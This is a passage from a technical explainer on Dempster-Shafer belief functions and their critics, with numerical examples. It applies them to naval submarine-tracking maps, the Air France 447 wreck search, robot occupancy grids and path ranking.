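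Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflict to the whole frame, so that disagreement becomes ignorance. Zadeh's middle bay again gets 0.0001, and 0.9999 is uncommitted. This is a sensible answer when two sources contradict each other and nobody knows why, but the result can depend on the order in which reports are combined. For example, suppose two reports each give 0.6 to "submarine" and a third gives 0.6 against it. If the software merges one of the supporting reports with the opposing one and then adds the other, support for "submarine" is 0.55. If it merges the two supporting reports first, support is 0.34. To avoid this, the software has to keep all the original reports and combine them in a single step.

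Neither of these changes helps with the five retellings of a rumour, because the retellings don't conflict. Thierry Denœux's cautious rule, which *Introduction to belief functions* (Denœux, 2023) lists among the theory's more advanced concepts, is meant for sources that may overlap. For simple reports of the same claim, it keeps only the strongest, so five reports of 0.3 give 0.3, and entering the same report twice changes nothing. Real corroboration doesn't raise the result either, so two separate witnesses at 0.6 still give 0.6. The rule also requires every source to leave some mass on the whole frame, so it cannot process Zadeh's original numbers until someone discounts them.

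Some critics would give up Dempster's rule. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that the theory is inconsistent if it both treats probabilities as a special case of belief functions and uses the rule to combine distinct bodies of evidence. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) keeps Shafer's basic concept but rebuilds the calculations without the rule, and gives the resulting numbers a betting interpretation.

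### The Bayesian objection

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, made the most thorough criticism, which does not depend on the examples of the bays or the doctors. He argued that the theory computes the wrong quantity. Support for a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence proves it, but an analyst deciding where to send a ship wants the probability that it is true.

One of Pearl's examples shows how far support can differ from probability. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey. Peter tosses a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half. But while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails proves that Paul will win, so the support for a win is 0. If Paul learns the filling, support rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on support would therefore pay to learn the filling, although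 the answer cannot change the odds.

Rules with exceptions cause similar trouble. Suppose a sensor picks up 90% of submarines that take the north channel and 70% of those that take the south channel. Whichever channel a submarine takes, the chance of a signal is at least 0.7. But if the analyst enters the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, a practice Pearl found to be common, the support for a signal is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below that minimum.

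Pearl also used an old puzzle about three prisoners to argue against the idea that a wide interval shows ignorance and a narrow one shows knowledge. Art, Bob and Carl each have a one-in-three chance of being the one prisoner who will be executed. A guard who knows which one it is, but may not tell Art his own fate, says that Carl will go free. If Art is the one who will die, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl. Let *g* be the chance that he names Carl in that case. Given the guard's answer, the probability that Art will die is *g* / (1 + *g*), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2 and equals 1/3 if the guard has no preference. Dempster's rule gives the interval [1/2, 1/2], which has zero width even though *g* is unknown.

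Kyburg showed in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that the intervals from Dempster's rule always lie inside those from ordinary updating on the same uncertain evidence, and may be narrower. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a combined interval covers every probability the evidence allows.

Pearl's alternative converts each mass into a likelihood ratio, the measure that Carr's officers used for signs of an attack. A report that supports a claim to degree *p* gets a ratio of 1 / (1 − *p*), so 0.6 becomes 2.5. Multiplying the ratios for two independent reports gives 6.25, the same ratio as converting their combined mass of 0.84. The two methods agree up to this point, but Pearl's also uses the base rate. If submarines are in the bay 5% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 19. One report then raises the probability to 0.12 and two raise it to 0.25, whereas the evidence interval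 for the same two reports was [0.84, 1].

An earlier calculation also used a 5% chance and gave a probability of 0.62 after one report. It took 0.6 as the witness's reliability after the analyst had considered everything, including how rare submarines are. Pearl's conversion takes 0.6 as the strength of the report before rarity is considered. Both are coherent, but if an analyst enters 0.6 without knowing which meaning the software uses, the resulting probability could be wrong by a factor of five. Entering the 5% as a further piece of evidence and applying Dempster's rule gives Pearl's figures exactly.

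Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, defended the SRI approach that Dezzy's builders had adopted. They held that evidential reasoning fits within classical probability and uses intervals of possible values to represent what the analyst does not know. According to Pearl's rejoinder, they accepted that support can be read as a probability of proof and argued that this probability is the best information an analyst has. They also held that Dempster's rule does not apply to the prisoners example, because the guard's answer depends on the process that chose the victim.

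Pearl replied that analysts usually know more than this, for example that one event is twice as likely as another or that two things are unrelated, and that belief functions can't express such knowledge well. Pearl also thought the proposed limit on the rule would confine it to trivial cases.

Shafer answers differently in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, arguing that the prisoners are first of all a problem for Bayesians. Strictly, Bayesians may update on new information only if they have a protocol, a model of how that information reaches them. If Art has no idea how the guard chooses whom to name, he cannot make a good Bayesian argument either. Pearl agrees that protocols matter but would rather assume a reasonable one than none. If a thousand guards, each unaware of the others, all named Carl and never Bob, anyone would conclude that Bob was the likely victim, but the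 belief-function calculation would stay at one half.

Nobody knew how often foreign submarines entered Swedish waters, so any base rate would have been a guess, and Ruspini and colleagues could fairly say that the evidence did not supply one. But leaving out the base rate is also risky, because it changes the result so much. An interval of [0.84, 1] looks like strong evidence of a submarine, and most readers will not realise that the probability would be 0.25 if submarines were there one day in twenty. The protocol for passing on reports matters too, because an analyst who sees only the reports that headquarters chose to pass on is in much the same position as Art.

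### What each method asks of the analyst

The methods require different judgements and give different results. The Bayesian row uses Pearl's conversion and a base rate of 5%.

| Method | Two reports of 0.6 for "submarine" | One report of 0.6 for, one of 0.6 against | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Support 0.84 | Interval [0.375, 0.625] | A mass for each report, a complete frame, independent sources |
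| Transferable belief model | Support 0.84 | 0.24 for each side, conflict 0.36 | Masses, independent sources, an interpretation of the conflict |
| Yager's rule | Support 0.84 | Interval [0.24, 0.76] | Masses, a complete frame, independent sources, all reports at once |
| Cautious rule | Support 0.6 | 0.24 for each side, conflict 0.36 | Masses that leave something uncommitted |
| Bayesian updating | Probability 0.25 | Probability 0.05 | A likelihood ratio for each report, a base rate, errors that are independent |

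No row of the table is right for every case, but comparing the results of two takes little work and can be more informative than using either alone. With the five reports of 0.3, Dempster's rule gives 0.83 and the cautious rule gives 0.3. From this gap, the analyst can see that the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the witnesses were independent, so the next step is to find out who had talked to whom. Similarly, when nobody knows the base rate, the analyst can try 1%, 5% and 20% to see whether the decision depends on it.

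More recent teaching still follows the same outline. *Introduction to belief functions*, a course lecture (Pichon, 2025), presents the theory as an extension of both probability and reasoning with sets, and lists defence and information fusion among its uses. This list is evidence of continuing interest in the theory, but it does not settle whether Pearl or his opponents were right.

### One number for a decision

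At some point a commander has to choose, and comparing the expected costs of different actions requires a single probability for each possibility. Smets's answer was the pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. It splits each mass equally among the possibilities it covers:

Pignistic probability of *x* = the sum of m(A) / (number of possibilities in A) over every set A that contains *x*

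In the earlier example with two vague reports, the masses were 0.3 on the middle bay, 0.3 on "north or middle", 0.2 on "middle or south" and 0.2 on all three. Splitting each mass equally among the bays it covers gives the middle bay 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.067 = 0.617, the north bay 0.217 and the south bay 0.167. If the transferable belief model has left some conflict on the empty set, the software has to rescale the masses before splitting them, so the rescaling is postponed until the decision rather than avoided.

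Xu and colleagues' system keeps the masses while it weighs evidence, and converts them to pignistic probabilities only when it has to recommend a test or a place to dig. Converting them late makes sense because a pignistic probability doesn't show how much of it came from evidence and how much from equal splitting. The user can ask why the system suggests a particular test and see the expected value of each alternative.

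The equal split also depends on how the analyst drew up the frame. A single report that assigns 0.6 to "submarine" gives it a pignistic probability of 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 if the only alternative is "no submarine". If the analyst divides that alternative into "log", "seal" and "wave", the same report gives 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. Dezert makes a related point about spreading probability evenly over a quantity. If a vessel's speed lies between 1 and 2 metres per second, the probability that it is below 1.5 is 1/2 when all speeds are treated as equally likely, but 2/3 when all travel times over one metre are.

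Pearl doubted that pignistic probabilities lead to sound decisions. In the prisoner puzzle, Art's pignistic probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives, so Art could have raised it without hearing the answer.

The choice among other conversions can also determine what an operator sees. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (Sudano, 2015) compares several in an aircraft identification example. The "self-consistent" version splits each mass among the possibilities it covers, in proportion to their probabilities, and repeats the calculation until the probabilities stop changing.

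| Identity | Evidence interval | Smets's pignistic probability | Self-consistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | [0.16, 0.73] | 0.398 | 0.542 |
| Neutral | [0.14, 0.64] | 0.343 | 0.387 |
| Unknown | [0.01, 0.39] | 0.153 | 0.032 |
| Hostile | [0.02, 0.26] | 0.105 | 0.039 |

Sudano's display shows only identities with a probability above 0.0455. The operator sees all four with Smets's version, but "unknown" and "hostile" disappear with the self-consistent version. Sudano, who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, considers this an advantage because it simplifies the decision. He reports that a measure of information content rises from 0.09 to 0.32, where 1 is certainty. But this increase comes from the rule for splitting the masses, not from any new sensor report, and the operator no longer sees "hostile" even though its plausibility is still 0.26.

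## Evidence maps: how they are computed and what their colours mean

To draw an evidence map, Dezzy combined the evidence separately for each small patch of sea. This gave each patch an interval, but the screen could show only one colour per patch. How the program spread and merged the reports, and which number it turned into a colour, therefore both affected what an analyst learned from the map.

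### From a sighting to a coloured area

Bergsten and colleagues describe the procedure in their overview of Dezzy. The program divides the sea into cells of 500 by 500 metres and works through five steps:

1. It places the weight of each new report, the *p* derived from its grade, in the cell where the sighting took place.
2. As time passes, it moves part of this weight into neighbouring cells, within limits set by the depth of the water.
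3. If weight reaches a cell that a sensor covers, and the sensor has given no signal, the program combines the weight with the sensor's detection probability by Dempster's rule. This lowers the weight in the cell and also the weight that can later move on past the sensor.
4. At each time step, it combines the weights that different reports have contributed to the same cell.
5. It drops a report when the weight has spread so far that it no longer carries any information.

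The overview doesn't give the share that moves at each step, the length of a step or the age at which a report drops out. To illustrate the effect with made-up values, suppose a channel is one cell wide, and at each step half of a cell's weight stays while a quarter moves to each of the two neighbouring cells.

| | Two cells west | One cell west | Cell of the sighting | One cell east | Two cells east |
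|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the sighting | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The total stays at 0.6 (apart from rounding) because nobody has changed their mind about the witness. But no single cell now has more than 0.23. On the screen, the coloured area grows and its colour fades.

This happens fast in open water. A submarine making 5 knots covers 2.3 kilometres in 15 minutes, the interval between maps in the builders' demonstration, and could then be in any of about 67 cells. After 45 minutes it could be in any of about 600, and a weight of 0.6 spread evenly over them leaves 0.001 in each. By then, a colour scale with fixed thresholds would show almost nothing, while one that adjusts to the highest value on the map would keep the area bright and make an old report look recent. The user has to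 know which scale the program uses.

If weight can move only one cell per step, a ten-minute step limits the imagined submarine to 3 kilometres an hour, or about 1.6 knots. A faster vessel would soon be outside the coloured area.

Each cell also has its own frame, with two possibilities, "at least one submarine here" and "none here". A sighting in one cell therefore does not count against a submarine in the next. This makes sense if several submarines may be present. If the analyst knows there is only one, a report that puts 0.6 on one position should lower the plausibility of every other position to 0.4, but the map does not show this.

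For the same reason, the map does not connect one sighting with the next. Suppose a second report comes in 15 minutes after the first, from 2 kilometres further east. If both witnesses saw the same vessel, it went east, and the weight that has spread west from the first sighting is out of date. The map keeps that weight because combining reports cell by cell can only add support. Dezzy handled connections between reports separately, when it ranked paths.

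Working cell by cell kept the calculation manageable. Bergsten and colleagues note that the maps did not produce the large number of alternatives that complicated the path ranking. The user could also ask for a map of a future moment, but the program then only spread the weight further, without estimating where the vessel's crew would want to go. The developers listed such estimates among possible improvements.

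### What a silent sensor contributes

Let *s* be the weight that reports have brought to a cell and *d* the probability that a sensor there would detect a submarine. If the sensor has been silent, "no submarine" gets a mass of *d* and the frame gets 1 − *d*. Dempster's rule then gives:

- conflict = *s* × *d*
- support for "submarine" = *s* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *s* × *d*)
- plausibility of "submarine" = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *s* × *d*)

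If a weight of 0.15 moves into the range of a sensor with a detection probability of 0.8 and the sensor detects nothing, the weight falls to 0.15 × 0.2 / 0.88 = 0.034. Little weight is left to move into the cells behind the sensor, so they stay pale.

Using the detection probability as a mass is reasonable here. Ignoring false alarms, a sensor of this quality detects nothing one time in five when a submarine is present, and every time when there is none. A failure to detect anything is therefore five times as likely without a submarine as with one, the same ratio that Pearl's conversion gives for a mass of 0.8.

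All this assumes that the sensor works. If there is a 50% chance that it is broken, discounting lowers the mass from 0.8 to 0.4.

Long silences are harder to handle. If the program treats each time step as new, independent evidence, three silent steps from the doubtful sensor would give a mass of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78 against a submarine, and the figure would climb towards 1 as the silence continued. But a broken sensor is silent every time, so the mass should never rise above 0.5. The builders' warning about two quick signals from one sensor must apply to two silences as well. Their overview does not describe what the program did with weight that stayed within range for several steps. A user could find out by entering one made-up report beside a sensor and watching whether the colour kept fading.

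Dezzy accounted for the fixed sensors automatically, but its builders admitted that users could not easily enter negative evidence of their own. The builders wanted to let an analyst mark an area on the map as less likely for a while, for example after ships had searched it thoroughly.

### One colour for four kinds of cell

Four example cells illustrate the information that a cell's colour can leave out. Cell A has one report, trusted to 0.6. Cell B has a sensor with a detection probability of 0.8 that has detected nothing. Cell C has no reports and no sensor coverage. Cell D has both the report from A and the silent sensor from B.

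Only cell D needs calculation. The report's 0.6 for a submarine and the sensor's 0.8 against one multiply to give a conflict of 0.48. The remaining products are 0.12 for "submarine", 0.32 for "no submarine" and 0.08 for the frame. Dividing them by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.23, 0.62 and 0.15, so the evidence interval for "submarine" is [0.23, 0.38].

| Cell | Evidence | Support | Plausibility | Pignistic probability | Odds of a submarine multiplied by |
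|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| B | Silent sensor, 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | Both | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

If the map is coloured by plausibility, cells A and C look the same. Most of an archipelago is like C, so nearly the whole map would have the strongest colour, with paler patches around the sensors. Such a map would help a commander find water that nobody has ruled out, but not the place where someone saw a periscope.

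Colouring by support leaves both B and C blank, even though a sensor covers B and nothing covers C. A ship's captain who took blank cells to be safe would usually be right about B, but would have no grounds for assuming that C was safe.

Pignistic probabilities give all four cells different values. But cell C, which has no evidence, gets 0.5, the same value as a cell with strong, evenly balanced evidence would. Taken literally, the 0.5 is also absurd, because 600 cells with no evidence would imply about 300 submarines.

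The last column of the table uses Pearl's conversion and shows the factor by which the evidence should multiply the analyst's starting odds, whatever they were. It avoids the 300 submarines and suits a colour scale with a neutral shade for 1, warm colours above it and cold ones below. It ranks the cells in the same order as the pignistic probabilities, with the empty cell C above D, because in D the sensor's failure to detect anything outweighs the report. But like the pignistic column, it gives the same value to no evidence and to balanced evidence.

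Shading the cells by the width of their intervals doesn't solve this, because it would present D as the best-known cell. D has the narrowest interval, 0.15, even though it is the only cell where the evidence disagrees. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) prove in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* that, with two possibilities, any informative observation that isn't completely certain reduces the uncommitted mass under Dempster's rule, even if it contradicts everything before it. Separate maps of support and plausibility distinguish the four cells, but the user still has to see the conflict of 0.48 to learn that a witness and a sensor disagree about D.

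It is unclear whether Dezzy's maps showed probability, support or plausibility. The overview's explanation of the method calls the mapped value the probability (*sannolikheten*) of finding at least one submarine in the cell. Its English appendix calls the same value a plausibility, though this may just be loose wording. The procedure looks most like support, since the colour starts at a sighting and fades with time and distance, whereas a map of true plausibility would be brightest where nobody had looked. The difference matters when reading a pale cell, because low support can mean that there is no evidence, while low plausibility always means that there is evidence against a submarine.

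The overview describes no test of how analysts read the colours. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps (2026)* cites two systematic reviews of research on how people read uncertain maps in other fields. It would be simple to test a system like Dezzy by showing analysts a map with cells of all four kinds and asking them where they would send a ship, which cells nobody has checked, and where the evidence conflicts. Their answers would show which mistakes each colour scale causes.

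### The search for Air France 447

Search planners usually draw their maps with Bayesian probability instead. In the best-documented recent case, the result depended on a sensor that had detected nothing. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, calculated that the wreck must lie within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last reported position, an area of more than 17,000 square kilometres. In July 2010, after three underwater searches had failed, it asked the American firm Metron to draw a probability map.

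Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they did it. They started with three accounts of where the aircraft might have come down:

- **Anywhere in the circle**, all places being equally likely (weight 0.35).
- **Near the last reported position**, as in nine earlier crashes in which pilots had lost control at cruising height (weight 0.35).
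- **Where the bodies had drifted from**, calculated backwards from where ships had found them using estimates of wind and current (weight 0.3).

The weights were judgements made with the BEA. The program drew 75,000 points from this mixture, each a possible position of the wreck. The map cells were used only to add up the points for display. For a moving target, each point would be a whole path through time, so it would record where the target had been, unlike the weight in a Dezzy cell.

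Every failed search then lowered the weight of the points it should have found:

new weight of a point = old weight × (1 − probability that the search would have found a wreck there) / the sum of this product over all points

The division makes the weights add up to 1 again, which causes the main difference from Dezzy's maps. Suppose the wreck is equally likely to be in either of two areas, and a search of one, with a detection probability of 0.77, finds nothing. The probability for the searched area falls from 0.5 to 0.19 and the probability for the other rises to 0.81, because the wreck must be in one of them. In Dezzy, a silent sensor made its own cell and those behind it paler but no other cell brighter.

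The figure of 0.77 comes from the real search. Each flight recorder carried a beacon that should have sent out sound pulses under water. For a month in June and July 2009, two ships towed hydrophones through the area without hearing either beacon. Stone and colleagues gave a hydrophone a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres to either side. They capped all their detection probabilities at this value because figures from manufacturers and operators tend to be too optimistic. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. Stone and colleagues weighted these cases 0.25 and 0.75, which gives 0.77.

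Wherever the hydrophones had passed, the weight therefore dropped to 0.23 of its earlier value before rescaling. According to INFORMS's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), BEA data from past crashes showed that beacons were highly reliable and that both would very rarely fail in the same crash. The analysts still had doubts, so they drew a second map assuming that neither beacon had worked. This map ignored the hydrophone search, so the area the search had covered gained more than a factor of four relative to unsearched areas, compared with the first map.

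The assumption also changed how complete the search seemed. In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2019) calculated that all the searches together had a 0.58 chance of finding the wreck. Without working beacons, that chance was 0.29.

The next search began near the centre of the circle in late March 2011 and found the wreck after about a week. It lay 3,900 metres down, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last reported position, in an area with a high probability on the second map. Hydrophones had already searched that area. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) puts one of them about 2,350 metres from the beacon on 22 June 2009 and about 2,000 metres away the next day. These are straight-line distances, and the hydrophone was some 1,700 metres above the seabed, so the horizontal distances were roughly 1,600 and 1,050 metres. Both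 were within the range that the analysts had assumed.

A second silent pass adds little to the first, because the silence may come from a dead beacon rather than a missed pulse, and a dead beacon is silent both times. Assuming the beacons survived or failed together, the probability of one silent pass is 0.28 even with the wreck in range, and the probability of two is 0.21. Treating the passes as independent would give 0.08, which is too low.

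Nobody has fully established that the beacons were not working. One was never found. Stone and colleagues report that the other gave no signal when testers connected it to a charged battery, and conclude that the crash had damaged it. The BEA says that this beacon's signal was not normal even with a new battery, but calls the test "not conclusive" because it took place more than two years after the accident. The hydrophone crews did not record the raw sound, so nobody could search it later for a faint pulse.

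Stone and colleagues think they should have estimated the beacons' condition and the wreck's position jointly, instead of drawing two maps. The probability that the beacons were dead would then have risen automatically as searches of other areas found nothing. They had done something similar for the first six days, when aircraft and ships found no debris. Suspecting that something unknown had gone wrong, they assumed a 0.7 probability that this search had been useless, which works like discounting an unreliable witness.

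*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447" (2014)* points out that the planners would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area the hydrophones had covered, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. A rectangle drawn up for the 2010 search was close to being this kind of mistake. Oceanographers had calculated it from the drift of bodies and debris and stated a 95% chance that it contained the wreck, but the wreck was outside it. Buoys that the French navy dropped a year after the crash showed how turbulent the currents there were.

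Positive evidence could also mislead the searchers. In May 2010 the French navy reported beacon-like signals in recordings one of its submarines had made the year before. The search ship left its planned area and spent 7 to 12 May searching about 300 square kilometres of seabed, 40 nautical miles from the wreck.

Stone and colleagues call the result a powerful illustration of the Bayesian approach and believe that using it in 2010 could have saved up to a year. But they made the map themselves, and one success is little evidence of how often such maps are right. The BEA itself planned in 2011 to search outwards from the centre and skip areas sonar had already covered, and it describes the Metron study as reinforcing that plan. Since the wreck lay 6.5 nautical miles from the centre of a 40-mile circle, a search on that plan could well have found it early without any map. The second map is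 better evidence for a narrower benefit, because it showed the planners, before the wreck was found, how strongly their picture depended on one assumption about a silent device.

### Grid maps in robotics

Robots build similar maps, called occupancy grids, to navigate. Each cell is either occupied or free, and laser scanner readings repeatedly update the grid. Berlenko and Krinkin name three widely used open-source mapping programs, including Google's Cartographer, all of which use Bayesian updating by default. Researchers are still studying evidential grids, which store one mass for "occupied", one for "free" and one for the frame. Ben Ayed and colleagues published a survey of them in 2025.

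Researchers have reported advantages for evidential grids, but Berlenko and Krinkin suspected that some of these came from the settings, because earlier comparisons had chosen the strength of a single laser reading separately for each method. In their first experiment, with three simulated robots, belief functions produced boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian method did. When they set both methods to give the same probability after one reading, without changing the rules for combining readings, the belief functions' boundaries were 22% less sharp than the Bayesian ones.

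They matched the methods through the pignistic probability. A reading that raises the Bayesian probability of "occupied" to 0.88 becomes a mass of 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on the frame, since 0.76 + 0.24/2 is also 0.88. With this matching, the Bayesian maps were slightly better in almost every test:

| Test | Cells right, Bayesian | Cells right, Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot, average of 15 runs | 99.3% | 99.1% |
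| Laser data from an Intel laboratory | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Laser data from a university building in Freiburg | 96.0% | 95.1% |

The difference hardly affected route planning. On maps from a simulation with several robots, a route planner succeeded in 99.8% of its tasks with either method. The result also depended on how the methods were matched. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched them by relative plausibility (the plausibility of "occupied" divided by the sum of the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free"), Dempster's rule gave sharper boundaries and smaller errors in all 15 runs. They tested this matching with only one simulated robot.

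They attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to the way Dempster's rule rescales after a conflict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the results differ even before any conflict. After two readings that agree on "occupied", the Bayesian probability is 0.982 and the pignistic one is 0.972. If the experiments had used relative plausibility both for the matching and for reading the final map, the two methods would have agreed exactly, except where the Bayesian program caps extreme values, because Dempster's rule multiplies the plausibilities of "occupied" and "free" in the same way that Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods. The experiments therefore compare ways of turning masses into one number at least as much as rules of combination.

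They also reveal little about a map like Dezzy's. A wall gets so many laser readings that the uncommitted mass soon shrinks to almost nothing, but a patch of sea may get only one report in a night, which leaves most of the mass uncommitted. Berlenko and Krinkin tested only single probabilities, not intervals.

One idea from robotics may carry over better. Moras and colleagues used conflict between successive readings to detect moving objects, because something is probably passing through a cell that is occupied at one moment and free the next. Conflict in a cell like D could similarly mean that the submarine has moved on, but it could also mean that the witness was wrong or the sensor was broken. The analyst can start to tell these apart by comparing the time of the sighting with the period when the sensor was silent, but a map of a single moment shows neither.

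## Ranked paths: how the order is computed and when it misleads

Dezzy ranked paths to connect the sightings of a whole night, which an evidence map does not do. Bergsten and Schubert published the full calculation in 1993, for the case where all true reports come from a single vessel.

### Reports as points, journeys as links

The model puts the reports in order of time and numbers them from 1 to *n*. It then needs two kinds of number:

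- ***p*ᵢ**, the weight of report *i*, is the mass on "the vessel was at this position at this time".
- ***q*ᵢⱼ**, the doubt about a direct journey from report *i* to a later report *j*, is the mass against the vessel having gone from one to the other without passing any other reported position on the way.

A path labels every report as true or false. With five reports, one path has reports 1, 4 and 5 true and reports 2 and 3 false, which means the vessel went from 1 to 4 to 5 on that path. Since each report has two labels, *n* reports give 2ⁿ paths, which is 4 for two reports, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. The set of all these paths is the frame.

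The weights come from the grading of the reports, but Dezzy calculated the doubts itself. According to the overview by Bergsten and colleagues, the program found the shortest route between two positions, around islands and shallows, and compared the speed this required with what a foreign submarine could presumably manage. Sensors between the two positions that had detected nothing, reported courses that didn't fit, and descriptions of different types of submarine all added to the doubt. Dezzy combined these separate doubts using Dempster's rule. If the speed gives a doubt of 0.3 and a sensor that detected nothing gives one of 0.5, the combined doubt *q* is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

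The speed part is sensitive to small errors by witnesses. Suppose two positions are 20 kilometres apart by water and the reports are an hour apart, so a vessel would have to travel at 10.8 knots. If doubt rises evenly from 0 at 5 knots to 1 at 15 knots, the doubt is 0.58. If one witness's watch was wrong by a quarter of an hour, the doubt calculated from the correct time could be as low as 0.36 or as high as 0.94.

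Bergsten and Schubert assume that all evidence, including the doubts, is independent. This is hard to satisfy when one sensor monitors a strait. With two reports west of the strait and two later ones east of it, four possible journeys pass the sensor, and the lack of a detection counts toward the doubt about each one. If the sensor was broken, all four doubts are wrong for the same reason, but the calculation still treats them as independent.

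### Two reports worked through

Suppose report 1 has a weight of 0.8, report 2 has a weight of 0.6, and the journey between them has a doubt of 0.5. Combining the two reports gives the masses in the left-hand column below. The doubt then splits each mass in half, according to whether the evidence against the journey holds.

| From the two reports | Evidence against the journey holds, 0.5 | Journey left open, 0.5 |
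|---|---|---|
| Both true, 0.48 | contradiction, 0.24 | both true, 0.24 |
| Report 1 true, report 2 open, 0.32 | only report 1 true, 0.16 | report 1 true, report 2 open, 0.16 |
| Report 2 true, report 1 open, 0.12 | only report 2 true, 0.06 | report 2 true, report 1 open, 0.06 |
| Both open, 0.08 | not both true, 0.04 | anything possible, 0.04 |

The conflict is 0.24, so we divide every other mass by 0.76. The support for a path is the mass in the cells that name exactly that path, and its plausibility adds the mass in the cells that leave it open. For example, "Both true" has a support of 0.24 / 0.76 = 0.32 and a plausibility of (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.04) / 0.76 = 0.66.

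| Path | Support | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports true | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Only report 1 true | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Only report 2 true | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

All three columns give the same order here, so it doesn't matter which one the program sorts by. The top path has a support of only 0.32, and the four supports add up to 0.61 because the remaining 0.39 isn't committed to any single path. An analyst who sees only the order might well brief a commander that the vessel went from the first position to the second, although a slightly larger *q*₁₂ would swap the top two paths.

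### What makes a path plausible

Nobody needs to fill in such a table for more reports, because Bergsten and Schubert derived formulas that give the result directly. The one for plausibility is short:

Plausibility of a path = (product of 1 − *p* over the reports it omits) × (product of 1 − *q* over the journeys it uses) / (1 − conflict)

The only evidence that counts against a path is evidence for a report assumed false in that path or evidence against a journey the path requires. For the path "only report 1 true", the formula gives (1 − 0.6) / 0.76 = 0.53, as in the table.

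The weights of the reports on the path do not appear in the formula, except through the conflict, which is the same for every path. Including a worthless report therefore doesn't lower a path's plausibility, as long as the vessel could have got there. Suppose the analyst barely believes two reports, giving each a weight of 0.1, and has no doubt that the vessel could easily have travelled between them. The path that treats both reports as true comes first whether the program sorts by plausibility, support or pignistic probability. Its plausibility is 1, compared with 0.9 for each report alone and 0.81 for neither. Its support is 0.01, while the other three paths have 0. Its pignistic probability is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for neither.

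This happens because a low weight counts as weak evidence for a report, not as evidence against it, even if the analyst thinks such reports are nearly always wrong.

### What gives a path support

Support is harder to earn, because it isn't enough that nothing contradicts the path. The evidence has to exclude all the other paths. Bergsten and Schubert set out three conditions:

1. **The vessel visited every report on the path.** For the first and last reports on it, this has to come from the reports themselves. A report in the middle can also qualify if the evidence rules out every way of getting past it.
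2. **Each journey on the path was possible.** The evidence against those journeys must be false.
3. **The vessel visited no other report.** The reports left out must be unreliable, and there must also be evidence that the vessel could not have called at those positions anyway.

Their example with three reports is the path on which reports 1 and 3 are true and report 2 is false. Its support is

*p*₁ × *p*₃ × (1 − *q*₁₃) × (1 − *p*₂) × [*q*₁₂ + (1 − *q*₁₂) × *q*₂₃] / (1 − conflict)

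The factors *p*₁ and *p*₃ come from condition 1, and the factor 1 − *q*₁₃ comes from condition 2. The rest of the numerator comes from condition 3. The bracket is the probability that the evidence blocks either the journey to report 2 or the journey onward from it, since one blocked journey rules out a detour.

Suppose reports 1 and 3 have weights of 0.8 and report 2 has a weight of 0.3. The direct journey has a doubt of 0.1, and each leg of the detour has a doubt of 0.5. The path that skips report 2 then has the interval [0.39, 0.81]. If the vessel had plenty of time for the detour and all three doubts were 0, the bracket and the support would both fall to 0. The evidence could then no longer rule out report 2, even though the case for it would be no stronger.

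Reports before a path's first point or after its last are even harder to exclude. A path that starts at report 5 gets support only to the extent that the evidence blocks the direct journeys from each of reports 1 to 4. If each doubt is 0.5, this multiplies the path's support by 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. Long lists of reports therefore tend to leave every path with little support.

Condition 1 can also raise the support for a weak report. Suppose reports 1 and 3 again have weights of 0.8, but report 2 has a weight of only 0.2. A silent sensor puts a doubt of 0.8 on the direct journey, while both legs of the detour are easy, with doubts of 0.1. The support for report 2 being true, whatever the path, is then 0.56. Most of this support comes from cases where reports 1 and 3 are both reliable and the evidence rules out a direct journey, so the vessel must have passed through the location in report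 2.

That reasoning is sound if the only channels are the one with the sensor and the one where the second witness stood. If there is a third channel that nobody was watching, the vessel could have used it without passing any reported position, and the sensor's silence is little evidence about report 2. The model counts a trip through the third channel as a direct journey, so a doubt taken from sensors on the shortest route is too high, and the model turns the excess into belief in a poor witness. Doubts based on speed are less prone to this error because a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so at least one of its legs must be at least as fast as the direct journey.

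### Why "all reports are false" never gains support

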